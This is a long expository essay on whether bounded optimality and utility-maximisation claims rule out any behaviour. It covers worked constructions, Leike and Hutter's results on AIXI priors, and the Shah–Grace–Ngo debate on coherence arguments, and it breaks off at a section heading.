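# Bounded optimality and its empirical content when machines and environments can be chosen freely

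## What does bounded optimality say, and what would make it empty?

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited time, memory and computing speed. An agent meets the standard if its program does at least as well as any other program could on the same machine, in the same environment, by the same measure of success. The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with an older standard, perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. Computing that action takes time, so no real agent is perfectly rational outside trivial settings.

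The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian formally defined bounded optimality in 1995. Psychologists later used it to explain why people behave as they do. To do this, they have to make their own assumptions about what kind of machine the brain is, which situations it has adapted to, and what counts as success for it. If they can choose these assumptions freely after watching the behaviour, then perhaps any behaviour would count as bounded-optimal, and calling someone bounded-optimal would tell us nothing about them. How far this worry holds depends on what the definition leaves open.

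### The definition

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, first describe an agent by its external behaviour. At each tick of a clock, the agent receives a percept (whatever it senses at that moment) and performs an action, which may be null while the agent is still thinking. Its *agent function* $f$ maps every possible history of percepts, including those that never occur, to the action the agent takes after that history.

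An *environment* $E$ is a set of states with a starting state and two functions. One gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The other gives the percept the agent receives in each state, which may reveal only part of that state. An agent function and an environment together determine a single history of states. Russell and Subramanian keep everything discrete and deterministic for simplicity, and they say that none of their results depends significantly on this.

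An agent consists of a machine and a program. The *machine* $M$ (Russell and Subramanian, like the psychologists, call it the architecture) is a fixed interpreter. On each tick it takes the program, the program's current internal state and the new percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and produces an updated internal state and an action. Every program $l$ that the machine can run therefore yields one agent function, $\text{Agent}(l, M)$. But many agent functions have no program that produces them on $M$. The functions that do make up the machine's *feasible set*. Feasibility is stricter than computability, because it requires a program that gives the right output on time on $M$, rather than one that gives it eventually.

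The last ingredient is the *performance measure* $U$, a function that assigns a number to each history of states. It sits outside the agent. It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and the agent itself may contain no representation of it. Where an agent might face any of several environments, the designer attaches a probability $p(E)$ to each of them, and this set with its probabilities is the *environment class* $\mathbf{E}$. The value of a program is then the score it can expect:

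$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{the state history that } \text{Agent}(l,M) \text{ generates in } E)$$

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value among all agent functions whatever. A *bounded-optimal* agent has a program with the highest value among the programs for its machine, whose set Russell and Subramanian write as $\mathcal{L}_M$:

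$$l_{\text{opt}} = \text{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The only change is the set being maximized over. Russell and Subramanian defend this change by arguing that programs generate both actions and deliberations, and that programs are what a designer controls.

Their example is chess under tournament rules, against human grandmasters, on an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational player would always make the move with the best expected result, and no program on that computer can play this way. One can write a program that searches every line of play to the end and then picks the best move, but under a real clock it would run out of time before it moved, so the agent function it produces on that machine is nothing like the ideal one.

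Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, about 67 million, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with some twenty million digits. Far fewer of these play legal chess. Since the number of programs is finite, at least one must have the best expected score, and every program that reaches that score is bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, whereas a perfectly rational one may not. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they were not ready to say which program is best. The standard still has content, because anyone can refute the claim that a particular chess program is bounded-optimal on this computer by producing another program for the same computer with a better expected score against the same opponents.

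### Claims that rule something out

The *empirical content* of a claim is the set of possible observations that it rules out. A claim that rules out none is *vacuous*. "The 8.15 bus never leaves early" has content, because seeing the bus leave at 8.14 would refute it. "The 8.15 bus leaves on time unless something interferes" has no content if the "something" can be anything and the only evidence needed for it is that the bus was early or late. The claim is then true whatever the bus does, so it doesn't help anyone plan a journey.

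Karl Popper built his account of science on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view that every genuine scientific theory is prohibitive: it rules out certain events, and observing one of them would refute it. His standing example of the opposite was psychoanalysis. He argued that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict the theories of Freud and Adler, and he considered this a weakness, although admirers took it for a strength. Popper also held that researchers have to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. The bus example fails this requirement because the speaker decides what the "something" was only after the bus has gone.

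### The designer and the observer

Bounded optimality leaves three things to be specified: the machine, the environment class and the performance measure. Whether it has empirical content depends on who specifies them and when.

Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality for designers looking for a program. The designer specifies the environment, the performance measure and the class of machines, proposes a way of constructing programs, and then proves that it yields bounded-optimal ones. They try this on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the zip code on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The program is a sequence of recognition networks, where slower networks are more accurate, and the machine acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. With 40 networks to draw on, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7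 per cent on the same hardware when six letters arrived each minute. In that setting, the definition of bounded optimality therefore excludes a sorter that uses only the best single network, and the difference in performance is large enough to matter to an engineer.

Later work in computer science also defines bounded optimality for a given machine and a given environment, leaving only the program to be found. One example is *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), which discusses the attempt to have software choose and tune learning algorithms.

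A smaller example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the designer's knowledge helps. A sorter can run three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The deadline falls uniformly at random between 0 and 10 seconds. The five-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The seven-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, for an expected value of 0.21, and the two-second procedure with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 0.16. Running several procedures in a row can match 0.25 but never beat it. A designer who knows the distribution of deadlines can thus reject a sorter that only ever runs the two-second procedure.

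An observer of the same sorter has less information. They see a box that takes 2 seconds over each letter and often picks the wrong bin. The box is bounded-optimal if every letter has a deadline of 3 seconds, because the other procedures would not finish in time. A deadline of 6 seconds would likewise make a box that took 5 seconds bounded-optimal, and a deadline of 8 would do the same for a box that took 7. An observer who may choose the deadline after watching therefore rules out none of these three sorters. It may also be unclear which part of the problem the observer has chosen. A deadline looks like a fact about the environment, but Russell and Subramanian treat it mainly as a constraint on the performance measure, because it changes the value of acting early or late. The three sorters cover only a small part of all possible behaviour. It takes a proof to establish whether the freedom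 to choose machines and environments as well could *rationalise* any behaviour, that is, supply a setting in which it is optimal.

*Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) applies Russell and Subramanian's definition to observed human behaviour, in a style of explanation that others call resource-rational analysis. The theorist posits a machine, a distribution of environments to which people have adapted and a utility function, then computes the best program and compares its behaviour with what people do. The theorist has some choice over each of the three. The environments might be the practice trials of the experiment, a lifetime's experience, or the conditions under which the species evolved. The utility might be the points scheme that the experimenter uses to reward participants, or a hypothesis about what people privately care about, such as novelty or avoiding risk.

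Lewis and colleagues recognize this danger, and they require the theorist to select the optimal program by its utility, never by its fit to the data being explained. This rule blocks the crudest form of cheating, but a theorist can still go back and posit another machine, and Lewis and colleagues allow some of the machine's parameters to be estimated from data. They also concede that when a bounded machine reproduces what people did, a different machine or a different distribution of environments might have reproduced it too.

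In *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that when the prediction fails, the theorist revises the theory of the bounds, while the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". One of their examples is Holmes and Cohen's work on rapid choices between two alternatives. Holmes and Cohen derived the best performance that suitable pools of neurons could achieve, and found that people fell short of it. They then proposed further bounds, including a noisy sense of time and a penalty for fine adjustments of strategy, under which people's performance might be optimal after all. The proposal may well be right, but a theorist who always responds to a misfit this way will never conclude that someone was not bounded-optimal.

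Economists developed related ideas separately. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats this proposal as the starting point of the literature on bounded rationality. Simon mostly studied agents that search until they find an option that meets a preset level of aspiration. He described how these agents decide without claiming that their programs were the best available.

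A 1985 game-theory theorem by Neyman comes closer. It concerns the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. If unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium strategy is to betray. But if the players are automata with fewer internal states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Russell and Subramanian consider this essentially a bounded-optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed. An economist who saw two people cooperate through most of a game of known length could use the theorem to argue that they were rational. That argument would depend on a claim about how much memory they had, and the economist would need some reason to believe that claim other than the cooperation itself.

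Some writers want to use bounded optimality to judge people as well as to explain them. An essay on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, suggests that when human choices depart from classical rationality, we may be comparing people with the wrong standard, and recommends bounded optimality instead. Anyone who judges people this way still has the observer's problem, because they can't say whether a person made the best use of their machine without some idea of what the machine is.

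### The question in exact form

A *description* $(M, \mathbf{E}, U)$ consists of a machine, an environment class and a performance measure, and $\text{Opt}(M, \mathbf{E}, U)$ is the set of agent functions that its bounded-optimal programs produce. A designer has one description, and the claim that an agent is bounded-optimal under it excludes every agent function outside $\text{Opt}(M, \mathbf{E}, U)$. Some of these functions are excluded because the machine cannot produce them, and the others because some other program scores higher. Only the exclusions for poor scores depend on optimality. If the performance measure gave every game of chess the same score, all programs would tie, and the claim would exclude only the functions the machine cannot produce.

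An observer has a whole set $R$ of descriptions that they are prepared to entertain, and "this agent is bounded-optimal" then means that at least one description in $R$ makes it so. With $F$ for the set of all agent functions that the agent's percepts and actions allow, the content of the claim is

$$\text{Content}(R) = F \setminus \bigcup_{(M, \mathbf{E}, U) \in R} \text{Opt}(M, \mathbf{E}, U)$$

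and the claim is vacuous when this set is empty. Adding descriptions to $R$ can never enlarge the content, and striking them out can never reduce it. The formula also flatters the observer somewhat, because it assumes that they can see the entire agent function. Anyone watching a real agent sees a finite stretch of action in the circumstances that happened to arise, and such a stretch refutes the claim only if no agent function in the union agrees with it.

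$R$ can range from the designer's single description to every conceivable description. The open question is which restrictions between these extremes, on the machine, the environment class and the performance measure, make "this agent is bounded-optimal" exclude some behaviour.

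## Can any behaviour be made bounded-optimal by choosing the machine or the environment?

Almost any behaviour can be made bounded-optimal. An observer who can choose the machine can make every agent function bounded-optimal. If the machine is fixed, the observer can still do this for every function in the machine's feasible set by choosing the environment class. The proofs of these results are original and use only Russell and Subramanian's definitions. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved related theorems in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by varying only the probabilities of the environments.

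A small example makes the constructions easier to check. A box has a light and a button. The light comes on twice, red or green each time, and after each light the agent either presses the button or waits. An agent function has to give an action for six percept histories, two of them one light long and four of them two lights long, so $F$ contains $2^6 = 64$ functions. Take this one as $f$:

| Lights so far | Action |
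|---|---|
| red | press |
| green | wait |
| red, red | wait |
| red, green | press |
| green, red | wait |
| green, green | press |

It has no obvious purpose, so it is a fair test of whether an observer can rationalise anything.

### Choosing the machine

For every agent function $f$ there is a machine $M_f$ on which $f$ is bounded-optimal, whatever the environment class and the performance measure. Let the internal state of $M_f$ be the list $i$ of percepts received so far. On each tick $M_f$ adds the new percept $o$ to the list and performs the action that $f$ gives for the longer list:

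$$M_f(l, i, o) = \langle\, io,\; f(io) \,\rangle$$

The right side of this equation does not depend on the program $l$, so every program produces $f$ and the feasible set is $\{f\}$. All programs therefore get the same score, and $f$ belongs to $\text{Opt}(M_f, \mathbf{E}, U)$ for every $\mathbf{E}$ and $U$. If the observer's set $R$ contains such a machine for each $f$, then $\text{Content}(R)$ is empty.

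For the box, $M_f$ is a device with the six-row table wired into it. Longer lives need larger tables, but any finite life needs only a finite one. Over an unlimited life, some agent functions are uncomputable, and an observer who accepts only computable machines would exclude them. That exclusion is useless in practice, because every finite stretch of behaviour is also consistent with some computable function.

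One could object that $M_f$ leaves nothing to optimise, but $f$ can also be optimal on a machine that can run worse programs. Suppose the four possible sequences of lights are equally likely and the agent earns a point for each press on green. Then $f$ expects half a point, because it never presses when the first light is green and always presses when the second is. Of the other 63 functions, 24 score less than $f$, 24 score more and 15 tie with it. An observer can build a machine whose programs are six-row tables. It runs any table that scores less than half a point as written, and replaces every other table with $f$'s. Its feasible set has 25 members, and $f$ is strictly the best of them. This construction works for every function except those with the lowest possible score, since no function scores lower. For those, the observer has to settle for a machine on which every feasible function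 ties.

This machine is plainly rigged, but a limit on memory can have a similar effect without looking rigged. In Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, a larger recognition network takes longer to run and needs more memory, so each machine can only hold networks up to some maximum running time. Of the three networks, the five-second one did best when the deadline could fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. But if an observer says that the sorter has no room for a network slower than 4 seconds, running the two-second network becomes bounded-optimal. No limit on memory makes it optimal to run only the seven-second network under these deadlines, because any memory with room for it also has room for the five-second one, which scores higher.

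$M_f$ also makes $f$ optimal in every environment and under every measure, which no more flexible machine does. If a machine can produce another function $g$ as well, then $f$ and $g$ give different actions after some percept history $h$. In an environment that presents $h$ whatever the agent does, and under a measure that awards a point only for $g$'s action at that moment, $g$ beats $f$. So an observer who thinks the agent could have implemented a different function has to specify something about the environment or the measure before calling $f$ optimal.

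### Choosing the environment and the measure

Now suppose somebody else has fixed the machine $M$, and $f$ is in its feasible set. The observer may choose the environment class and the measure.

A constant measure makes $f$ trivially optimal, because all programs tie. A better construction has the environment's state record every percept and action, and sets $U$ to 1 if each recorded action is the one $f$ gives for the percepts before it, and to 0 otherwise. An agent with $f$ as its agent function always scores 1, the maximum, so $f$ is bounded-optimal. This measure scores a whole trajectory, as in the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function over trajectories.

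Other functions may also score 1. Suppose the class contains a single deterministic environment, so that the agent with function $f$ meets one particular sequence of percepts. Let $g$ be any function that agrees with $f$ along this sequence, even if it differs elsewhere. At the starting state both receive the same percept and take the same action, so the environment moves to the same next state, and the same is true at every later tick. The two functions therefore generate the same state history, and every measure gives them the same score. If the box shows red and then green, $f$ presses twice. Sixteen of the 64 functions, including $f$, do this, and all sixteen are optimal.

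To make $f$ the only optimum, the observer needs a distribution over environments that covers every percept history. For each complete sequence of percepts $s$, let $E_s$ be the environment that presents $s$ whatever the agent does, and give each $E_s$ a positive probability $p(s)$. Under the recording measure, the value of a function $g$ is

$$V(g) = \sum_s p(s)\,\big[\,g \text{ acts as } f \text{ does throughout } s\,\big]$$

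where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The value of $f$ is 1. Any other function departs from $f$ after some history, loses the whole weight of every sequence that begins with that history, and so scores less than 1. If the box shows its four sequences with probability ¼ each, a function that differs from $f$ only after "red, green" scores ¾, and one that differs only after a first red scores ½. For an agent with an unlimited life there are too many endless sequences to give each a positive probability, but one endless sequence for each finite history is enough, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

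Full coverage is also necessary if every agent function is feasible. If some history never arises when the agent follows $f$, then a function that differs from $f$ only after that history gets the same score.

None of this helps with a function that the machine cannot produce. With the machine fixed and everything else free, the claim of bounded optimality excludes exactly

$$F \setminus \text{Feasible}(M)$$

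and this set can be large. Suppose the box contains a machine with no memory, which can respond only to the light that is on at the moment. It can produce four functions: always press, always wait, press only on red, press only on green. The function $f$ in the table is not one of them, because it presses on a first red and waits on a second. The claim that the agent is bounded-optimal on this machine excludes 60 of the 64 functions. But all 60 exclusions come from the machine, and an observer who said only "this agent runs on a machine with no memory", without mentioning optimality, would exclude the same 60.

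### Choosing only the environment

An observer might also have to accept a given performance measure, such as an experimenter's published points scheme. If the observer can still choose the environment class, they can make every feasible function bounded-optimal, whatever the measure is, by choosing an environment in which actions change nothing. Every program then generates the same state history and gets the same score.

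An agent's optimality is probably unimpressive if nothing the agent does matters. A stricter claim is that $f$ beats every other function. An observer can also make this claim true with the measure fixed, under two conditions.

The measure has to depend on what the agent does. For each tick $t$ at which the observer wants to pin $f$ down, there must be two state histories that are identical up to $t$, diverge afterwards, and receive different scores. A constant measure fails this test, and so does a measure that depends only on the starting state. If the measure does not depend on anything after tick 100, no environment can make one action at tick 150 better than another.

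The states also have to be rich enough to hold a record that does not affect the score. Each state can be treated as a pair made up of a situation, which the score depends on, and a record, which holds the script of percepts and how far the script has run.

Given both conditions, make one environment $E_h$ for each percept history $h$. It presents the percepts in $h$ regardless of what the agent does, and the situation develops in the same way until $h$ is complete. If the agent then takes the action $f(h)$, the situation follows the course with the higher score, $b_h$. Otherwise it follows the course with the lower score, $c_h$. With a positive probability $p(h)$ on each environment and a finite life, the lead of $f$ over any other function $g$ is

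$$V(f) - V(g) = \sum_{h\,:\,g(h) \neq f(h)} p(h)\,(b_h - c_h) > 0$$

Suppose the box can drop a sweet, and the fixed measure is 1 if a sweet has dropped by the end and 0 if not. There are six equally likely environments, and in each a sweet drops only if the agent takes $f$'s action after one particular history. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until the lights have ruled some out. A function that differs from $f$ in $k$ of the six rows scores $1 - k/6$, so $f$ scores 1 and its opposite scores 0. So the arbitrary table $f$ is the unique best way to pursue an ordinary goal, getting a sweet.

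Without the record, strictness can fail. Suppose there are only two states, good and bad, which the agent can see, and the measure counts the ticks spent in the good state. The agent presses in the bad state, stays there, and presses again on its last turn. In every deterministic environment where this can happen, pressing in the bad state leads back to the bad state, so waiting is never worse. No distribution over such environments therefore makes the second press strictly better than waiting. The observer can defend the second press only by claiming that waiting would also have failed.

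### One run and a whole agent function

An observer of the box who sees red, press, green, press learns two of the table's six rows. If the light came on twenty times, one run would show 20 of 2,097,150 rows.

This weakens the exclusions that survive. The machine with no memory rules out 60 of the 64 functions but only four of the 16 possible runs of the box (four sequences of lights times four sequences of actions). Those four are the runs in which the agent responds differently to the same colour. No program on this machine implements $f$. But if the lights come up red and then green, an agent that follows $f$ presses twice, as the always-press program would, so an observer would see nothing inconsistent with the machine.

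Resetting the box and running it again would fill in the other rows. People are harder to reset, because a participant who has done a task once remembers it. The second run then continues the percept history of the first, so the observer still sees only one run of one function.

The gap between a run and a function also means that some apparent counterevidence does not refute a claim of optimality. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that a policy with the best possible value at the start takes optimal actions on every history it can reach in that environment, but not necessarily on others. A mail sorter that jams on foreign postcodes may be bounded-optimal for a class in which every letter is domestic. If it jams on a foreign letter, that shows only that the claim depends on the class, and an observer who is free to choose the class can say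 that it never included foreign letters.

### Choosing only the weights

Leike and Hutter's results bear on whether freedom to choose the environment class is less of a problem when the class must include every environment. They concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. Each percept AIXI receives includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts with a probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as percepts arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. It has unlimited computing power, so no actual computer can run it.

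AIXI's starting probabilities come from a universal Turing machine, a computer that can simulate any other computer. An environment whose shortest program on this machine is $K$ bits long gets a probability of about $2^{-K}$, so simpler environments get more weight. The length of the shortest program depends on which universal machine is chosen as the reference, and Leike and Hutter ask what happens to AIXI when this choice is unlucky or malicious.

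AIXI's reference machine sets the weights $p(E)$ on the environments. The word "machine" is misleading, because the reference machine is not hardware that AIXI runs on, and changing it does not change what AIXI can do. In the notation of bounded optimality, the feasible set is all of $F$, the measure is discounted reward, the set of environments is fixed, and only their probabilities vary. Every environment must keep a positive probability, so an observer can't discard the inconvenient ones.

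This narrow freedom is enough. Take any computable policy $\pi$ (their name for an agent function), any universal mixture of environments $\xi$ and any small number $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and gives reward 0 forever after the first departure. They then form the new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

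An agent that follows $\pi$ gets the same percepts from $\nu$ as from $\xi$, so it never gathers evidence against $\nu$, and the weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is just under 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. As long as the expected value of following $\pi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior.

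If the agent has a finite lifetime, the proviso about rewards is unnecessary, because there are only finitely many histories and $\varepsilon$ can be smaller than the value of $\pi$ at all of them. Every policy then has a set of weights under which AIXI must follow it at every step. With an unlimited lifetime, AIXI can be made to match any computable policy's value to within any chosen margin, in every environment.

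For finite lifetimes they also have an *indifference prior*, one fixed set of weights under which all policies tie. The first bits of each program scramble the agent's actions, and every scrambling is equally likely, so the agent's choices have no effect on what it should expect. The result is the same as in the environment where nothing matters, but it comes from averaging over environments in which actions do matter.

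The damage extends to a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence in 2007 as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$$

Apart from the machine, this is the formula for the value of a program, with $w_\nu$ in place of $p(E)$. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the test use the same weights. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with other weights can score as close to the minimum as one likes. They also show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes under some choice of weights.

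*Pareto optimality* is a standard that uses no weights. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not dominate $\pi$. This result doesn't depend on the observer choosing anything after the fact. It holds because the class is large enough to contain, for every program and every rival that acts differently, an environment where the program does better. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that act at random.

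*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more favourable to the universal prior, calling it "not an arbitrary choice" and presenting the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. Its argument supports giving more weight to simple environments, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic weights also come from a universal machine. Whether requiring simplicity could exclude such machines is a separate question.

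Freedom to choose the machine causes less trouble for prediction. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor reference machine can make the bound on a predictor's errors arbitrarily large, but still finite. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it learns from its mistakes, whereas an agent that never departs from $\pi$ never finds out what would have happened if it had.

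More exploration can overcome this. Leike concludes in his thesis that the only nontrivial criterion of optimality that doesn't depend on the weights is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the agent's value to approach the best possible value in the long run in every environment of the class. Some agents that explore deliberately achieve it. But it is of little use to an observer, because an agent can behave foolishly for any finite time and still satisfy it. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can satisfy a weak form of it by walking into a trap, where the best available reward is low and easy to get.

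Leike and Hutter also identify two settings in which dogmatic weights don't prevent AIXI from doing well. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats to later rewards don't affect its choices. With a longer horizon, dogmatic weights can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. The second setting is a class of environments in which the current percept contains all the relevant information and the agent can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent. In these environments, AIXI's value converges to the best possible, provided it looks further and further ahead as time goes on.

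## Is this the same problem as giving an agent a utility function over trajectories?

The two problems overlap but are not the same. One construction in the last section used a performance measure that rewards an agent for doing exactly what $f$ does. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used nearly the same measure to argue against a different claim, that highly capable agents must behave as if they were pursuing goals. An observer who already knows the performance measure can't use Shah's construction, but can still make any behaviour bounded-optimal by choosing the machine.

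### Shah's argument

An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns a number to every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if they were doing this. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. Roughly, they require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences don't run in a circle, that a very small change in probabilities doesn't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change which one it prefers.

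*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that anyone who violates these axioms will lose things they value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If they start with an apple, they would pay a little to swap it for a quince, pay again to swap the quince for a pear, and pay again to swap the pear for an apple. They would end up with an apple again, but less money.

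Some writers on AI concluded that a very capable system would have stopped all such losses, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that this is dangerous if its goals differ from ours. Shah objected that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in any ordinary sense, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any agent function $f$ and, for each percept history $h$ and action $a$, let

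$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = f(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent collects 1 point at every tick. For the box with two lights, the function in the six-row table scores 2 points, and any function that differs from it on the lights that come up scores less.

The formula needs a small change if actions affect how long the agent keeps going. Suppose waiting on a first red made the box show four lights instead of two. An agent that waited would lose the first point but could earn three by following $f$ from then on, which is more than the two it would earn by always following $f$. Giving no points after the first departure from $f$ solves this.

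Shah's argument covers even random behaviour. If a random number generator controls a robot's motors, some utility function gives 1 to whatever sequence of twitches results and 0 to every other sequence. If the robot breaks down after an hour, the sequence that gets 1 includes the breakdown. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible would instead avoid breaking down, and it might stockpile spare parts. Knowing that the random robot maximises *some* utility function doesn't let anyone predict whether it will do these things.

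Katja Grace disputes the conclusion Shah's readers drew, but she accepts the construction and adds two more ways to explain the twitching creature's behavior. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she writes that the creature might want the whole universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included, or might be indifferent between all outcomes.

The axioms don't rule any of this out, because an observer sees only one history and can fit a consistent ranking to it by ranking it first. The person with the fruit looks inconsistent only if the observer counts the apple at the end as the same outcome as the apple at the beginning.

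### States and trajectories

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined this condition in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He distinguished two ways of applying the axioms to an agent that acts over time. The outcomes can be states, which are snapshots of the world, or whole trajectories.

His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, when it could have stayed put. Let $V$ be the value in dollars that the agent attaches to being in each city. If only states matter, its three choices imply

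$$V(\text{San Jose}) - 50 > V(\text{San Francisco})$$
$$V(\text{Berkeley}) - 50 > V(\text{San Jose})$$
$$V(\text{San Francisco}) - 50 > V(\text{Berkeley})$$

Adding these inequalities gives $-150 > 0$, so no utility function over the three cities fits the trip. But if the agent cares about trajectories, it may like going round in a circle. Grace makes the same point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

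A rule that utility may depend only on states would therefore restore some content to the claim. Ngo gives two reasons against this rule. First, it excludes sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one time may not contain enough information to determine whether this has happened, since the records for earlier years may be lost or false. Second, most people care to some extent about how a result came about, as when they keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone.

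He also doubts that anyone's behaviour would violate the rule. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburned, so the third inequality should contain a new state, San Francisco′. Adding up the inequalities then gives only $V(\text{San Francisco}') > V(\text{San Francisco}) + 150$, which is odd but consistent. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind for no reason. But the axioms allow the memory of having refused to matter enormously.

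Someone's beliefs can also justify their choices. The traveller might have expected to find a fortune in San Jose, then in Berkeley, then back in San Francisco. An observer who sees only a limited number of choices can always find some starting beliefs that justify them. In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic weights make AIXI follow any chosen policy by making it expect no further reward if it deviates.

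Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use an openly subjective idea of goal-directedness. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the general argument. His point about memory seems right even if the definitions are wrong. If a state can contain a complete record of the past, a utility function over states can represent anything that a utility function over trajectories can. So restricting utility functions to states works only if somebody also decides which differences between states count.

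### Which differences may count

One reply to Shah tries to settle this by restricting which trajectories a utility function may distinguish. It groups two trajectories together if no optimiser in our part of the universe, whether a person, a company or natural selection, is likely to tell them apart, and it lets utility depend only on the group. No such optimiser is likely to care whether a robot twitched in one random sequence or another, so both sequences fall into the same group. No admissible utility function can then prefer the sequence that happened, and Shah's construction fails.

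The box example shows how much a restriction on preferences can exclude. Suppose that utility can depend only on the number of presses, that all four sequences of lights can come up, and that pressing doesn't affect the lights. The function $f$ presses once on red-red, twice on red-green, not at all on green-red, and once on green-green. Because an agent can produce any number of presses whatever the lights do, one that implements $f$ can be optimal only if it is indifferent between zero, one and two presses.

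So only a constant utility function rationalises $f$, and the same is true of 15 of the other 63 functions. If the observer also has to avoid ties, only six of the 64 functions can be rationalised: always wait, always press, and the four that press exactly once regardless of the lights.

The groups are hard to justify because the axioms don't help to answer the empirical question of which features of the world optimisers care about. Shah made a similar complaint about the step from maximising utility to having goals. He agreed that people will probably build AI systems with recognisable goals, but only because of facts about people. Still, the proposal gives the claim content, and its defenders need evidence about what optimisers care about. That evidence may be easy to get in a laboratory, because an experimenter who pays for presses has good reason to think that participants care about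 the number of presses.

We can also ask people. If someone says the two offers of ice cream were the same to them, their choices are inconsistent by their own account. Their answer is evidence that we couldn't get from observing behaviour alone, and this method doesn't work for a thermostat.

### The best way to predict a system

Another participant in the debate accepted that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but argued that this is the wrong test of goal-directedness. On this view, a system seems goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. The model may be best because it saves time or because it gives a shorter description. Asking what you would play if you wanted to win is a faster way to predict a chess program's next move than working through its code by hand. A twitching robot does not seem goal-directed by the standard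 of description length, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and searches for the action with the highest utility.

This rules out Shah's function as an explanation, because writing down the $U$ that makes $f$ optimal requires writing down $f$. For the box, the table takes six bits, and "maximise $U$" takes those six bits plus a description of maximising. An explanation using $U$ is always longer than the table and never more accurate.

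But the test depends on who is predicting. Many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things, and Shah pointed out that this gives them no reason to fear that it will take over the world. The version about short descriptions depends less on the predictor, since changing the programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. For a short record of behaviour, though, this amount may be larger than the difference between the descriptions. The next section discusses whether a preference for simplicity can also exclude contrived machines.

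### Pressure on agents that can change

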